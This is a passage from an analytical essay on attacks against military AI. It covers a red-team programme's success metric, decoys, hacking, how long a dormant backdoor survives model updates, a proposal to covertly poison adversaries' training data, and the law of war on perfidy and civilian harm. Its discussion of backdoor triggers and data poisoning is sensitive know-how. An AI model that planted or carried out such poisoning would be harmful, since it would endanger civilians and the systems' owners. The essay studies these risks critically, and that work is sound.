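R  =  1 / ( a × P  +  b × T  +  c × C )
```

T and C are the time and money it took to produce the attack, scaled to a common range, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. The goal is to raise R by 40 percent between the first experiment and the fourth.

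Suppose the weights are equal and P, T and C all start at 0.8, which makes R 1.25. If the attackers then halve their time and cost but slow the vehicle no further, R rises by 50 percent, to about 1.88. They would have passed their target without doing any more damage. That is reasonable for judging whether a commander would choose the attack, since commanders care about speed and price. But the only effect on the vehicle that the score measures is degradation. A team that steered the vehicle at full speed into an ambush would gain nothing on P, although it would have shown far more control than one that stopped it.

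So far the public record consists of contracts. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems in February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four months of preparation before the first exercise. If that schedule began with BAE's award, the trials on the ground vehicle will run until early 2027 and those on the drone until late that year.

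SABER appears to have published no results yet. The programme is classified Secret and its researchers need DARPA's approval to publish, so a continued lack of published results wouldn't show that the attacks had failed. The programme also excludes language models, so even a full report would provide little information about decision-support systems like Maven.

### Jamming, decoys, hacking and bombing

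Armed forces fooled automated targeting long before it used machine learning. During the Vietnam War, the US Air Force used computers to process data from sensors in the jungles of Laos and find North Vietnamese supplies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this expensive project as mildly successful at best and "easily spoofed by the enemy on the ground".

*Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) gives a more recent example. In January 2025, Maurin was serving in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, where he made a fake radio call pretending to be in a trench that his side might already have lost. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, coming out to check the trench. One radio call had revealed who held the position.

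Decoys work on a larger scale too. Russia sends unarmed foam and wooden drones along with its armed ones. They carry a lens that makes them look like armed drones on radar, which would deceive a radar operator with no learned software at all. Maurin puts their price below $10,000, and the price of a Western interceptor missile at several hundred thousand dollars or more. Their advantage depends on how the defender responds:

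```
$10,000 decoy against a $500,000 missile:           defender spends 50 times as much
$10,000 decoy against a $2,500 interceptor drone:   attacker spends 4 times as much
```

Ukraine now makes interceptor drones at about the lower price, so this kind of deception can lose its economic advantage as well.

Maurin wants armies to aim deception at the whole automated chain of sensing and classification, but he acknowledges that the effect of deception on classifiers is "not an observed result". He founded a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial reason to claim more.

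Hacking is the closest alternative to these attacks. Smith and Ingram argue for it, but they assume that the attacker already has access to the computers, and they rely on other researchers' work rather than on tests against a weapon. An intruder can slow the software down or flood its users with false alarms without much mathematics. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used tool for building models. The package reached people who build AI, but the reported damage was ordinary theft of usernames and files from the machines that installed it.

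But an intruder may also hack a system to carry out a poisoning attack. Someone who gets into a database of training images can delete it or change some of the labels. The owner will notice a deletion quickly and restore a backup, while wrong labels might survive through several generations of the model. Deletion therefore suits an attacker who wants an immediate effect, though one preparing for a war in three years may prefer to change the labels.

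Bombing is even more direct. In the 2026 war in the Gulf, Iran struck two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. According to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, the damage was moderate but the disruption was extensive, including to banking. An attacker can usually see whether a bomb has worked. But bombing is an open act of war, whereas a state can poison a model in peacetime, deny it, and affect every copy at once. Compared with the alternatives, poisoning is probably most attractive before a war starts and least attractive in the middle of a battle.

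### How long the attack stays usable

Attacks on learned systems tend to become less effective once they have been used. Maurin expects a false signature to work, if at all, only during a "window of first exposure", because a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise the fake afterwards. An armed force therefore has reason to save its best attacks for an important day.

A backdoor seems well suited to this, and Hershkovitz warns that adversaries could leave one dormant until a crisis. The trouble is that the attacker can't easily check on it. Suppose the owner updates the model four times a year and the backdoor has a 90 percent chance of surviving each update:

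```
chance that it still works after three years  =  0.9^12  ≈  28%
```

The true rate could be higher, since clean training strengthened the backdoor in one of the experiments on agents. It could also be zero, if the owner switched to another supplier's model. Testing the trigger would settle the question but might reveal the trigger. A jammer may be cruder, but its crew can test it on the morning of an attack. A general who can't find out whether a weapon works will hesitate to plan an offensive around it, but may be glad to have it as an extra.

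### A proposal to poison adversaries' data in peacetime

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposes that the United States secretly corrupt the data that adversaries such as China and Russia use for their military AI. He makes the proposal in a personal capacity in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published in a series from the US Military Academy at West Point.

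Conti relies on Title 50 of the US Code, which covers covert action, in which the government tries to influence conditions abroad while hiding its role. Such an operation requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. Intelligence agencies would lead and the Pentagon would supply expertise, much as in the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden. Because covert action doesn't require a war, the poisoning could start years before one.

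He considers recruiting an engineer inside the adversary's programme the most effective way to deliver the poison, but also the hardest and riskiest. It would get around the problems of reach and knowledge, since the engineer has access to the data and knows how the model works. The operation would then look much like ordinary espionage, with poisoning as one of several things the agent could do.

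Title 50 determines who in the US government may approve an operation, but not whether the operation is lawful under international law. Conti accepts that the laws of war don't bind covert action outside armed conflict, but recommends following their principles anyway. Planners who did so would poison only military systems, act only when they expected a concrete military advantage, and design triggers that work only in clearly military situations.

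He is cautious about the benefits. He says corrupted data "may statistically increase the likelihood of misidentification", which is degradation, the lowest degree of control. He also hopes that adversaries will lose confidence in their AI and fall back on slower human decisions. It is hard to get both benefits from the same operation, because an adversary will keep trusting the system unless it suspects poisoning, in which case it will look for the poison and retrain.

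Conti also expects retaliation, and thinks the United States is particularly vulnerable because its military uses open-source, commercial and foreign data. By his account, the country might lose more than its rivals if poisoning became normal practice. Hershkovitz supports several of his warnings about military systems by citing Conti's essay, which proposes using such attacks.

### Ruses, perfidy and civilian deaths

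The law of war permits a good deal of deception. Article 37 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions allows ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means making him believe that the law entitles him to protection or obliges him to protect someone else, while intending to betray that belief. Pretending to be a civilian is one of the treaty's examples. The United States hasn't ratified the Protocol but accepts a ban on killing or wounding by perfidy.

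Striped trucks, the decoy guns at Zhurihe, and a patch that hides a tank from a detector are all ordinary ruses. A backdoor that makes the detector label a tank as a bus is a harder case, because a bus is normally a civilian object, which the enemy may not attack. Article 37 doesn't apply if the tank only drives past, since the deception hasn't killed anyone. But if the crew uses the false label to get close and open fire, the deception looks much more like perfidy.

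If the label "bus" existed only inside a computer, the crew's lawyer might argue that nobody believed it. That argument is weaker if an operator saw the word on a screen and held fire. Conti's essay doesn't discuss perfidy, but under this rule it is legally safer for an attacker to hide a tank than to disguise it as something civilian.

The greater danger to civilians comes from what a misled weapon does next. Suppose enemy drones search an area with 20 military and 80 civilian vehicles, and each drone keeps looking until its detector flags a target:

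| State of the detector | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles hit per 100 strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Misses half the military vehicles | 10 | 1.6 | 14 |
| Worse at everything | 10 | 8 | 44 |

In the second row, the poison only hides vehicles, as the poisoner intended. Civilians still suffer because the drones that would have hit those vehicles hit something else instead. A trigger limited to military situations, as Conti suggests, would prevent the outcome in the third row but not the one in the second. The poison would do no extra harm in the second row if the drones flew home when they found nothing, but the poisoner doesn't control whether they do.

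Conti acknowledges that poisoning could lead to physical destruction, and that the adversary might blame the United States for civilian deaths if it found evidence of interference. Both sides would bear some legal responsibility. Additional Protocol I requires whoever launches an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, even if their detector has been poisoned. It also requires each side to take constant care to spare civilians in its military operations. Tricking an enemy into bombing a grain store that feeds a town couldn't be a lawful ruse, because a ruse must not break other rules of the law of war.

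### When civilian data becomes a military target

Armed forces increasingly use data that nobody collected for war, which gives their enemies a reason to corrupt it. Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that the growth of AI analysis makes corrupting data a possible military strategy, one that could profoundly affect civilian uses of data. They note that Russia, China and Israel are adopting decision-support systems, and that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases.

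This might happen with phone location data. Sherman (2026) writes that US Central Command received reports of an adversary, probably Iran, using commercially sold location data to track and target American forces in the Middle East, in what he calls the first known case. An obvious defence would be to falsify that data, adding fake phones so that an empty desert camp appears to hold a thousand soldiers, or making a full camp appear deserted.

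The same records may also help a city plan its roads or a relief agency estimate how many people have fled a town. The army couldn't tell those users which records were false without also telling the enemy. A few invented phones at a remote camp would probably hurt nobody, but data brokers combine and resell what they buy, so the false records could spread well beyond the place they were meant to protect.

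Lawyers disagree about how far the law of war protects data. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Data as a Military Objective* argues that some data can be a lawful target, such as a digital log that a weapon needs in order to work. It treats dual-use data as a harder case, such as a commercial database that an adversary uses to attack service members and their families. The adversary's use could turn the database into a military objective, even though most of the people who rely on it are civilians. The rule of proportionality would still require an army to weigh the harm to those civilians before corrupting the database. That harm is difficult to estimate when the army doesn't know who has bought copies.
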